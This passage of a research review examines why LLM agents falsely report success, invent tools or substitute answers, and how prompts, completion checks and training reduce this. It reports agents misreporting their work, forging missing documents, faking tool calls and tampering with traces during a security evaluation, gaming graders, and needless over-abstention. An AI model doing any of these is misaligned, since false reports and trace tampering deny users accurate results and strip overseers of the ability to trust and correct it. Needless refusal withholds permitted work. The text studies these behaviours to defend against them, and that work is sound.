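The peer-reviewed version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026 with an experiment on four models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and withheld its answer if it judged the two responses inconsistent. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each wrong answer lost one point. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern, so a developer who compared versions by accuracy would have rejected the fix.

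These results are about scoring finished models, and a score changes a model's parameters only if developers train on it. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) also separates the rewards used in training from the influence of leaderboards on which models companies release. Training and evaluation overlap when researchers use the same material for both, as they do with GSM8K, a collection of math word problems. Developers can also choose other rewards, as OpenAI did after o3 when it rewarded models for admitting failure.

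A further difficulty is that an agent usually has the information it would need for an honest report. A model asked for an unknown birthday does not. The *Nature* paper includes a theorem about pretrained models that shows why this matters. If *e* is the share of a model's answers that are false, then

*e* ≥ 2*c* − *v*/*w* − *δ*.

Here *c* is the error rate when the model's own probabilities are used to sort valid answers from false ones, *v* and *w* are the numbers of valid and false answers to the question, and *δ* is a measure of poor calibration that pretraining tends to keep small. For a birthday that never appeared in the training data, sorting is no better than chance, so *c* is 0.5. There are two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 false ones. If *δ* is negligible, at least 99% of the model's answers will be false.

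When an agent says "I sent the email", its context shows whether it made the tool call. Telling true reports from false ones should be easy, *c* should be close to 0, and the theorem gives no reason to expect errors. False reports about an agent's own actions therefore need a different explanation from wrong birthdays.

### What the grader can see

The second premise is plainly true of a grader that reads only the final message. If an agent reports that Harlow Foods placed 12 orders, such a grader cannot tell that the figure belongs to Harrow Foods. The best evidence that this has affected a leading model comes from OpenAI, which said of its o3 model that graders had rewarded attempts that only looked successful. An AI grader that reads the whole trace may not be much better, since the judges Advani tested did little better than guessing.

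But many graders check the result itself, for example by comparing a number with the answer key or by running tests on code. With such a grader, neither a false claim of success nor an honest admission of failure gets any reward. The effect of getting no reward depends on the training algorithm. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which is widely used to train models to reason, the model makes several attempts at the same task. The algorithm makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard problem, and two are right.

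| Attempts | Reward for each | Difference from the average of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 right answers | 1 | +0.75 |
| 5 wrong answers | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 admission that it cannot solve the problem | 0 | −0.25 |

The algorithm discourages admitting to having no answer exactly as much as giving a wrong one, and only an attempt can earn a reward. Ravikumar argues that such rewards select against declining, and that models carry the habit of attempting an answer over to tasks where they should decline.

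By the same arithmetic, if the task is impossible, all eight attempts score 0, none differs from the average, and the algorithm doesn't change the model. A grader that checks the environment therefore neither rewards nor discourages false claims on impossible tasks. For training with such graders, the argument holds only if a habit rewarded on feasible tasks carries over to impossible ones.

### Whether reasoning training increases invented tool use

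*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test. Its benchmark, SimpleToolHalluBench, has two requests for each of 296 tools. In one condition, the user asks for a named tool, but the model has no tools. In the other, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both, the model should say that the tool is missing. The researchers count it as a hallucination if the model invents a tool or misuses the irrelevant one.

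They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on tasks that require tools. One version had to write out its reasoning before acting, and the other called tools directly.

| Version | Hallucination with no tool | Hallucination with an irrelevant tool | Average reward on the tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
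| Trained to reason, then act | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Training the model only on GSM8K, which involves no tools, also increased hallucination. This supports the idea that the habit carries over. The model had not simply become worse at following instructions, because the version trained to reason and act scored 59.8 on a standard test of that ability, down only slightly from 62.4 before training.

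Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase in hallucination is tied most closely to reasoning, and less to reinforcement learning in general. But in their table, the version that reasoned also learned the tool tasks much better, with a reward gain of 0.23 compared with 0.06, so hallucination may have risen with the amount the model learned, whatever the method. Comparing the two versions at the same reward would help settle this.

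Their results for Qwen3 test the effect of reasoning more directly, because a user can switch the model's extended reasoning on or off without changing its parameters. When the 8-billion-parameter model had an irrelevant tool, it misused or invented tools in 36.2% of cases with reasoning off and 56.8% with reasoning on. With no tool, the rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.4%, or about four more responses out of 296. The increases for the 32-billion-parameter model were also small, from 46.6% to 50.7% with an irrelevant tool and from 5.1% to 8.8% with no tool. Even with reasoning on, both Qwen3 models invented missing tools far less often than Qwen2.5 did before any extra training. A model's training seems to matter more than whether it reasons at length.

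All of these models are small by current standards, and the tasks take a single step. A search for a 2026 replication found none, and Ravikumar relies on the original results. Some related evidence comes from question answering. Ravikumar cites AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark on which models trained to reason abstained 24% less on average, although that average covers only two pairs of models. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) cites a second 2025 study, which also found such training can make models worse at abstaining.

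The effect is probably avoidable. *ASTRA* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which irrelevant tools are included in the agent's tool list. Agents performed worst when trained without these irrelevant tools, which the researchers attribute to the agents never having to reject a plausible but wrong tool. The comparison does not measure how often agents invent tools, but it suggests that agents learn to decline an option when some training tasks require them to.

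### Neurons linked to over-compliance

Reinforcement learning does not seem to be the whole explanation, because Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, found signs of the tendency in models that had only been pretrained. They looked for neurons, the individual computing units of a model, whose activity accompanies false answers. They asked six open models each trivia question ten times and, for each model, kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then used a simple classifier to select the neurons that best predicted a wrong answer.

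A classifier using fewer than one in a thousand of the neurons in Google's Gemma-3-27B identified false trivia answers with 83.6% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for a classifier using the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

Gao and colleagues next changed the strength of these neurons while the models responded to four kinds of prompt:

- questions with a false premise, such as one about a cat's feathers
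- passages containing false information
- challenges to a correct answer
- harmful requests

Amplifying the neurons generally made the models go along with the prompt more often, and weakening them had the opposite effect. The researchers call this tendency over-compliance. It resembles Roig's over-helpfulness because in both cases the model satisfies the form of a request at the expense of accuracy.

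The same neurons also predicted false answers in the pretrained versions of the models. Instruction tuning, in which a model learns to respond to requests, changed these neurons less than it changed the average neuron, though the difference was modest for most of the models. Later training may therefore preserve or strengthen an existing tendency rather than create one.

None of this involved agents or tools. Amplification did not always increase compliance steadily, perhaps because, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, it can push a model into states that never occur in normal use. For Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier was right only 43.1% of the time on questions about things that do not exist, worse than with random neurons. Those questions are the closest to Roig's missing companies.

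### DeepSeek before and after further training

Under a simple version of the training argument, more training on agentic tasks should produce more false claims and substitutions. Yet overall failures, at least, fell sharply between two DeepSeek models with the same architecture. V3 failed 40.6% of its runs on KAMI, and V3.1 failed 7.8%. Roig credits reinforcement learning after pretraining, although the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of anything else DeepSeek changed between the two releases.

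V3.1 still substituted companies. Roig did not analyse V3's traces, so it is unknown whether V3 did this more or less often. Training may remove the failures that its tasks and graders expose and leave the rest, which could explain both the improvement and the remaining substitutions. If no training task asks about a missing company, the model has no chance to learn to answer 0.

Roig suggests instead that tuning models to be helpful makes them substitute, but does not test this hypothesis. A test would compare versions of one model with and without such tuning on questions about missing companies. The improvement with the Q602 hint fits both explanations, because an explicit rule could either supply missing guidance or override a habit learned in tuning.

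### Why the request can matter more than the model

An explanation based on training must also account for why a model invents an answer to one request and refuses another. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, 270 coding requests that nobody could satisfy and 91 similar ones that were feasible. Some of the impossible requests contradicted a mathematical theorem, and others named software that does not exist. When a user on a deadline asked for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", a fictional JavaScript package, DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models answered that request as if the package existed.

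Overall, the models wrote code with no basis in fact for 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. For the other 15%, they found a sound alternative, such as correcting a misspelled name. The best model wrote such baseless code for 23% of the requests and the worst for 90%. Even so, differences between requests accounted for 34% of the variance in outcomes, and differences between models for only 15%.

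Models caught misspelled package names 86% of the time but invented code for 94% of the fictional JavaScript packages with ordinary-looking names. They also invented code more often when the request was presented as being for internal documentation (64% of cases) than when it was presented as coming from someone learning the language (43%), though the two groups contained different tasks.

Much of this looks like missing knowledge, since a model can't tell from a plausible name that a package doesn't exist. Larger models were much better at recognising theoretical impossibilities, with a failure rate of 32% compared with 84% for the smallest. The difference was smaller for nonexistent software and features, where the failure rates were 61% and 88%.

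Missing knowledge alone does not explain why the errors were so one-sided. Only one of 1,547 responses to feasible requests was a wrongful refusal. A model that is unsure which packages exist should sometimes doubt a real one, unless it also has a strong preference for attempting the task. This evidence is only suggestive, because the real packages may have been well known.

The variance figures do not rule out training as a cause either. If all 17 models had learned the same preference from similar training, it would not show up as a difference between them. The figures also depend on which models and requests the researchers chose, and about half the variance is due to neither the model alone nor the request alone. Dasu and colleagues tested single responses rather than agents, so the models could not look a package up.

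### Error, habit or deception

There are three main ways to interpret a false report, and some researchers combine them.

On the first reading, the agent makes a false claim because it is mistaken about what happened. Kalai and colleagues similarly write that hallucinations "originate simply as errors in binary classification". *MIRAGE-Bench* treats false completion as a kind of hallucination.

On the second reading, the false report is a learned habit. Training has made a confident result the usual way to end a task, so the model produces one even when its context shows that the task failed. The guessing argument, the work on over-compliance and Roig's hypothesis about helpfulness all support this reading.

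On the third reading, the agent is deceiving the user, meaning that it makes the false report because the report will mislead. Lemkin accused Replit's agent of lying, and *Scheming in the wild* files an invented backtest under strategic deception. Guo and colleagues also use the word in "upward deception", but their formal definition does not require a motive:

Φ(report, goal) > Φ(trace, goal).

Φ is 1 if the task appears to have succeeded and 0 otherwise, so an honest mistake could meet the condition. Guo and colleagues write that they do not mean "a maliciously learned policy", but they also describe the agent as exploiting what the user cannot see, a stronger claim that the formula does not test.

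Three kinds of evidence could help distinguish these readings: signs in the trace that the agent had recognised its failure, reports that change when the user can check them, and an internal representation of the truth that contradicts the report.

### Signs that the agent recognised its failure

An error message in the context shows that the information was available, but the model may not have used it. If the model describes the problem in its own text, that is better evidence that it recognized the problem. Maverick called its 100 customers "hypothetical" before writing them to the answer file as fact, and DeepSeek often acknowledged that it was using another company. Both agents had described the problem correctly, so simple error does not explain these cases.

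These acknowledgments also weaken the case for deception, because the agents left them in a trace that the user could open. Nothing in these runs suggests that the agents treated the trace as private, although they may have.

Dasu and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising a problem and acting on it. In about 19% of the responses with invented code, the model first warned that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible. A user who can read the warning has not been deceived. The percentage is rough, because the AI judge and a human reader agreed about the model's behaviour in only 67% of the 42 cases they both assessed.

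Other traces suggest error rather than deception. Before falsely reporting success, Qwen3-Max-Thinking often assumed that its action had worked, and agents in *MIRAGE-Bench* usually gave no sign of noticing that the last step was impossible. However, written reasoning can leave things out, so the absence of any mention of a problem is weaker evidence than an explicit acknowledgment of one.

### Whether the report changes when the user can check

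A deceptive agent has a reason to report more honestly when the user is likely to catch a lie. False reports caused by habit or error should not depend on the chance of being caught. To test for deception, researchers could give an agent the same broken tool many times, telling it in half the runs that the user will read the full trace and in the rest that the user will see only the final message. None of the studies described here ran this test.

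The closest comparison is Advani's finding that false success was much rarer in the phone company tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. This difference would be expected if the agents were deceiving, but also under Advani's simpler suggestion that customers' feedback let the agents correct themselves. The tasks differ in too many other ways for us to tell which explanation is right.

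Guo and colleagues varied how agents could report a failure. Agents concealed fewer failures when they didn't have to use a fixed answer format, and far fewer when they had a tool for reporting a broken file reader. Neither change made it easier for the user to check what the agent said, so these results fit a habit of filling in the expected answer better than an attempt to mislead. In the *Nature* experiment, models also abstained more often when the prompt offered more credit for abstaining, which suggests that their preference for answering can change.

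The best evidence for deception comes from the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in, some of which faked tool calls and tested ways to tamper with their traces. It is hard to explain this as a mistake about what had happened or as a stock closing phrase, because the agents were trying to change what a reader would see. But they were also attacking other computers during a security evaluation, so their behaviour does not establish that a coding agent is being deceptive when it falsely reports updating 15 files.

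### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal activity, could in principle show that a model represents a tool call as failed while it writes that the call succeeded. *H-Neurons* does not show this, because it identified its neurons using questions that a model got wrong in all ten attempts, so the model may have had no correct answer to contradict.

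Yin and colleagues studied something closer to the behaviour of agents. They trained a classifier on a model's internal activity to tell correct from hallucinated responses to the same requests. In the later layers, its accuracy was a little over 14 percentage points above chance, or about 64%. The activity therefore differs somewhat between the two kinds of response, but the difference could reflect uncertainty or an unfamiliar request just as well as knowledge that the tool is missing.

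A better experiment would train a classifier on the model's internal activity during ordinary runs to detect whether the last tool call had succeeded. Researchers would then apply it when an agent makes a false report. If the classifier indicated that the call had failed, the agent probably was not mistaken about what happened. Altering that internal activity and observing whether the report changed would show whether the model was using the information. A habit and an intention to mislead could still produce the same result, so researchers would need to combine this with the experiment on checking.

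### What the evidence leaves open

Each of the three readings remains plausible for some cases. Error is the natural explanation when a tool returns a misleading result or the agent never checked the outcome. It does not explain runs in which the agent described the failure and then delivered a result anyway.

Learned habit explains those runs, the scarcity of wrongful refusals and the effect of answer formats. Its advantage comes partly from being vague, since almost any repeated behaviour could count as a habit. It would be hard to defend if agents consistently reported more honestly when told that the user would read the trace, with nothing else changed.

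Deception remains a serious explanation for the agents that tampered with their traces. The published evidence neither shows that everyday false reports are deceptive nor rules it out. A high rate of falsely reported success doesn't show which of the three explanations is right, because all of them predict a high rate.

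## What reduces these failures

Developers can change an agent's instructions, the software around the agent, or the model itself. Instructions are the easiest to change, and researchers have measured their effects best.

### Giving the agent a way to report failure

Many prompts tell an agent to rely on its tools without telling it what to do when a tool returns nothing useful. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) examined the standard prompts of nine frameworks for building agents and found that none covered this case.

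The researchers then asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for invented facts that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. They forced the model to call the tool, which always returned something unusable. A response counted as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning, or if it declined for a false reason, such as having no access to account balances. The table shows the results for 688 questions.

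| Change to the prompt | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| None (the prompt tells the model to base its answer on the tool's value) | 14.1% |
| Adds an instruction to verify the result | 6.5% |
| Replaces the original instruction with one to verify the result | 4.5% |
| Adds a required line, "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", before the answer | 0.9% |

Sethi and colleagues conclude that the status line works because it gives the model something to report instead of an answer. But the added text also lists what counts as a failure, including errors, empty results, redacted values and unreadable text. Those are most of the failures in the benchmark, so the instruction may work partly by warning the model about them in advance, like the hint in KAMI's Q602, which described the exact gap the agent would encounter. The line was less effective in the frameworks' own prompts.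 With CrewAI's prompt, dishonest responses fell from 28.3% to 6.1%. The researchers did not test the status line on the three other models in their study.

A program can read the status line without interpreting the rest of the message. At least 99.69% of the responses marked "FAILED" were honest reports. But every tool call in the experiment had failed, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have looked just as reliable. The experiment cannot show whether the status line also makes agents discard good results.

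The way a tool reported its failure also had a large effect on honesty. With the original prompt, the model gave no dishonest responses when the tool returned an explicit error. When the tool reported success but put "[REDACTED]" where the value should have been, 45.3% of responses were dishonest. Sethi and colleagues propose that developers have software check each result and turn any unusable one into an explicit error before the model receives it, but they did not test this.

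An explicit error message does not always stop a model from claiming success. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 requests, each with the record of a visibly failed tool call. With an ordinary prompt, 22.8% of responses falsely claimed success. In the first three models tested, the rate was 85% when the request forced a choice between answers and close to zero when the request was neutral. Pressure from the user is the likely reason for the difference, but the tasks in these groups also differed, so the wording may not explain all of it.

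An instruction to disclose failures and make no unsupported claims reduced the rate of false success to 9.3%. Requiring a form with four fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action) reduced it to 0.8%. The general instruction lowered the rate from 34% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for Nvidia's Nemotron Super 3. With the form, no model exceeded 2%. Useful responses, such as asking the user to upload a missing file again, rose from 74.9% to 98.8%.

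The form probably helps because it gives the agent a place to state the failure, which a forced choice does not. Consistent with this, Guo and colleagues found that agents hid fewer failures without a fixed answer format. Their general instruction to report anything unusual had a weaker effect than the form.

Zhu and colleagues changed the wording, rules and layout together, so they cannot tell which mattered. Their annotators could also recognise responses that used the form. Since every task was blocked, this study doesn't measure needless refusal either.

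### How much needless refusal prompts cause

Liu and colleagues tested two instructions by adding one or the other to every task in AGENTABSTAIN. The mild instruction lets the agent ask a question or decline if it cannot complete the request correctly. The strong one tells the agent to check that the request is clear, consistent and possible, and not to proceed if any check fails. Each task has a feasible version and one that calls for abstention, so the results show both how much an instruction helps when the agent should abstain and how much it hurts when the task is feasible.

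| Model and added instruction | Correct on feasible tasks | Correct when it should abstain | Both versions correct | Needless abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, none | 91.7% | 44.0% | 40.1% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, mild | 86.8% | 65.5% | 55.6% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, strong | 84.7% | 75.1% | 62.9% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, none | 86.9% | 43.0% | 36.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, mild | 80.5% | 58.4% | 47.8% | 14.5% |
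| DeepSeek V4 Pro, strong | 87.6% | 67.0% | 58.2% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, none | 76.1% | 79.0% | 59.1% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, mild | 65.9% | 87.7% | 55.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, strong | 56.4% | 92.9% | 51.2% | 40.7% |

The strong instruction greatly improved the two models that had been too ready to act, but it made Claude Opus 4.7, which was already cautious, abstain on two in five feasible tasks.

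To explain the difference, Liu and colleagues separate an agent's ability to tell the two kinds of task apart from its general readiness to act. Let *H* be the share of tasks calling for abstention on which the agent abstains, and *F* the share of feasible tasks on which it abstains needlessly. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher *d*′ means that the agent distinguishes the tasks better, and a positive *c* means that it leans towards acting. For Opus, the strong instruction changed *c* from 0.01 to −0.65 but left *d*′ almost unchanged (1.73 and 1.77), so the model became more cautious without becoming more discerning. For Gemini, *c* fell from 0.85 to 0.24 and *d*′ rose from 1.49 to 1.90.

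Liu and colleagues wrote the strong instruction knowing all eight kinds of problem in the benchmark, so a developer who doesn't know what will go wrong should expect a smaller gain. With one run per task, differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance, including Opus's fall from 59.1% to 55.5% with the mild instruction. But Opus's fall with the strong instruction is too large to dismiss. Developers should also test such instructions on feasible tasks, and retest them whenever they change models.

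In 17.8% of runs where agents should not have acted, they held back but did not tell the user that anything was wrong. Requiring a status line could plausibly help, though none of these studies tested it for this purpose.

Better instructions to look for problems would not be enough. In tasks where the problem appeared only during the run, 74% of failures came after the agent had received evidence of it in a tool result and carried on anyway. Only 23% came from runs in which the evidence never appeared.

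### Checking claims before closing a task

Prompts rely on the model to report honestly. In a completion check, software compares the agent's report with the trace and the records before the user receives the report.

Suppose an airline customer asks an agent to cancel booking K7Q2, refund the $240 fare to her card and email her a confirmation. The agent looks up the customer, the booking and the fare rules. It then makes two write calls, meaning calls that change something, to cancel the booking and issue the refund. Both return a success message. The agent drafts a reply that it has cancelled the booking, refunded $240 to the card and sent the email. The check works like this:

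1. The software holds back the reply and lists the three claims, each with its booking, amount or address.
2. It searches the trace for a successful write call that matches each claim. It finds one for the cancellation and one for the refund, but none for the email.
3. It reads back the booking and payment records. The booking has the status "cancelled", but the payment record shows $240 of travel credit and no card refund.
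4. Two claims have failed, so the software keeps the task open and returns the results to the agent. The agent can send the email, but it should pass the refund to a person instead of issuing another, because the customer might end up with both the credit and the money.
5. The software repeats the check on the next draft and closes the task only when every claim agrees with the records.

The agent had made five tool calls, and the first check adds two, an increase of 40%. The percentage would be lower in a long run with few write calls, because the number of added calls depends on how many records the check has to read back. Searching the trace needs no tool calls, but another model may have to extract the claims from the reply, and that model can make mistakes.

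The next table shows what this check would do with different errors in the refund.

| What happened | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| The agent never requested a refund | Caught in the trace |
| The refund call returned an error | Caught in the trace |
| The tool returned success but saved nothing | Caught by reading the record |
| The agent refunded $204 and reported $240 | Caught in the trace |
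| The agent owed $240, refunded $204 and reported $204 | Missed |
| The agent refunded the wrong booking and named that booking in its reply | Missed |
| Company policy did not allow the refund | Missed |
| The agent did not send the email and did not mention it | Missed |

In each of the missed errors, the agent's claims agree with the records. If the software compared the records with the customer's request as well as the agent's reply, it would catch the wrong booking, the missing email and, where the request states the fare, the wrong amount. The policy violation needs a separate check against the fare rules.

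*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes a real version of the wrong-booking problem. A coding agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a repository and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a new branch (a separate line of versions), and the pull request it was supposed to update followed a different one. Reading back the new branch would have confirmed the push without revealing the mistake. To catch it, the software would have had to open the pull request, where the user expected to find the changes.

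Of the false claims the study examined, 69.3% overstated how far the task had succeeded. The largest group, 110 claims, overstated how complete the work was, and another 56 treated a partial result as proof that everything worked. In one case, a plugin passed a test that used a stand-in for the real service, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging. Checking the test result against the trace would have found no discrepancy, because the test did pass, but it never used the real service.

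None of the studies cited here measured how many false reports a completion check prevents in use, or what it costs. The closest evidence comes from the AGENTABSTAIN benchmark, whose scoring compares the agent's reply with the trace. In 115 runs, the agent took the action it should have withheld and then told the user it had held back. A judge that read only the reply would have passed all 115. Comparing the reply with the trace caught 98, and the other 17 were on tasks the benchmark scores by the reply alone.

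A completion check comes too late for an irreversible action, such as the cancellation that left the traveller in AGENTABSTAIN without a flight. In another AGENTABSTAIN task, three models requested a simulated bank transfer of $5,000,000, which failed only because the account held too little money. Software can place a checkpoint before such calls. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), as described by Liu and colleagues, proposes a checkpoint that blocks a call if the instruction is incomplete, a required verification is missing or the agent lacks authority. The agent must then ask, verify or hand over to a person.

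Like a cautious prompt, a checkpoint can cause needless refusals, but it doesn't have to cover every call. Only 176 of the 541 tools in AGENTABSTAIN change anything. An airline could let its agent look up anything without a check, but require a confirmed seat on the new flight before the agent cancels the old one.

### Managing the context

Removing irrelevant text from the context can help a great deal, as Hong, Troynikov and Huber found when they gave models only the relevant parts of long conversation histories. But the researchers already knew which parts were relevant. An agent or its software has to choose what to keep, and can remove something the agent needs.

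Removing outdated tool results from the context is one of the safer choices. In the refund example, the agent's first lookup shows K7Q2 as confirmed, which is no longer true once the agent cancels it. After each write call, the software can read the record again and replace the old result with the new one. It should keep the original in a log outside the context, because a reviewer may need it to see what the agent knew when it acted. The completion check in this example already reads the record back, so replacing the result would add few calls.

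Summaries of an agent's actions should include the evidence for them. "Refund issued" is shorter than the original call and its result, but the agent can't later tell from it whether the refund reached the card. A better entry would include the booking, the amount, the payment method, the tool's response and the refund's status when last checked. Software should copy these details from the trace, because the model could make them up, just as the coding agent made up lists of tool calls in its replies. None of the sources here reports a controlled measurement of either method.

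There is better evidence on dividing the work among subagents, which each start with a fresh context. Smyth and colleagues ran their file-review tasks another 1,200 times with six models. They required the agent to delegate substantial parts of the review in half of the runs and prohibited delegation in the other half. The tasks were otherwise identical.

Agents that had to delegate to subagents covered more of the files. But when a review was still incomplete, the final report was misleading in a large majority of cases. A fresh context can help an agent do more of the work without making it more honest about what it did. The main agent should therefore ask each subagent for a list of the files it opened, and the software should compare that list with the subagent's trace.

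Guo and colleagues tried a simpler kind of division. They took tasks in which agents had to download a document and then answer a question about it, and removed the question. The share of runs in which the agent did not report the failed download fell from 90% to 70% for DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus and from 90% to 76.3% for Kimi K2, but hardly changed for GLM-4.5. Separating the steps gives the agent fewer other things to report, but the agents still forged the missing documents about as often as before, or slightly more often.

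The last option is to load only what a task needs. KAMI's agents received every tool's description for every task, although Roig notes that no task needed the web or version-control tools. Removing those descriptions would have saved few tokens, because KAMI's descriptions are short. The saving would be greater with tool collections that take up tens of thousands of tokens, as some do.

With databases, the software can load the list of tables first, then fetch details only for the tables the question requires. This would not help when the misleading column is in a required table, as in Roig's six-table task.

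The agent framework can matter as much as any of these choices. When Liu and colleagues ran Kimi K2.5 in a different framework, the share of AGENTABSTAIN pairs it handled correctly rose from 33.5% to 45.4%. GPT-5.5's share fell by 2.5 percentage points when they switched its framework. The frameworks differ in many ways, so these results don't show that context management caused the changes. Developers should still test a method with the model and framework they intend to use.

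### Training models to admit failure

Training could make the model report honestly by default, without a special prompt for each task. The difficulty is rewarding the model for admitting failure without teaching it to give up.

Suppose a correct result earns 1 point and an honest admission of failure earns *h*. A false claim of success earns 1 if the grader misses it and 0 if the grader catches it. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the grader misses a share *m* of false claims, the model's expected scores are:

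| Behaviour | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Gives up at once and admits it | *h* |
| Tries, and reports the outcome honestly | *p* + (1 − *p*)*h* |
| Tries, and always claims success | *p* + (1 − *p*)*m* |

Trying the task and reporting the result honestly scores higher on average than giving up, as long as *h*, the reward for admitting failure, is below 1 and the task is possible. It scores higher than always claiming success only if *h* is greater than *m*, the share of false claims the grader misses. For example, if the grader misses 30% of false claims and an admission is worth 0.2, always claiming success scores higher. Raising the reward for admissions to 0.5 reverses this. But the calculation leaves out the work an attempt takes, and when that is large, the higher reward also makes giving up more attractive. A better grader avoids this trade-off, and comparing claims with the trace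 and records would be one way to build it.

Another approach is to reward the work and the report on it separately. In OpenAI's "confessions" method of December 2025, the model writes a report that training rewards only for honesty. The model has less reason to hide a fault if admitting it in this report cannot lower the score for the work.

The model is also trained to produce a separate report that scores well with a grader, so it might learn to report small faults convincingly and leave out a large one. Users would then trust the report more than they should. A defender of the method can reply that omitting the large fault earns no extra reward if the rewards are truly separate, and that the truth should be easier to produce than a consistent false account.

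This reply is reasonable when the grader can check the report against the trace, but weaker otherwise, because a report that only sounds honest may then earn the same reward as an honest one. The reply also does not cover errors the model has not noticed. Developers can test for the problem with tasks in which they know what the agent did, such as the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, and compare each admission with the measured coverage.

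Other researchers have suggested training methods without testing them. Guo and colleagues call for training that makes final reports reflect a task's actual progress. Sethi and colleagues suggest training models to produce their status line. Liu and colleagues suggest using their pairs of tasks to teach models when to act and when to abstain. Training on these pairs has an advantage over training on failed tasks alone, because a model that always abstains gets one task in each pair wrong.

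Released models offer indirect evidence that judgment can improve without reducing ability. On AGENTABSTAIN, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash were about equally good at the feasible tasks, but Pro was correct 20.7 percentage points more often when it should have abstained. DeepSeek V4 Pro distinguished the two kinds of task hardly better than DeepSeek V3.2 (*d*′ was 1.32 versus 1.27) and had a stronger bias towards acting (*c* rose from 0.49 to 0.76). Liu and colleagues write that training which rewards action would produce this pattern. The models in each comparison may differ in size and other ways, so neither result isolates the effect of training.
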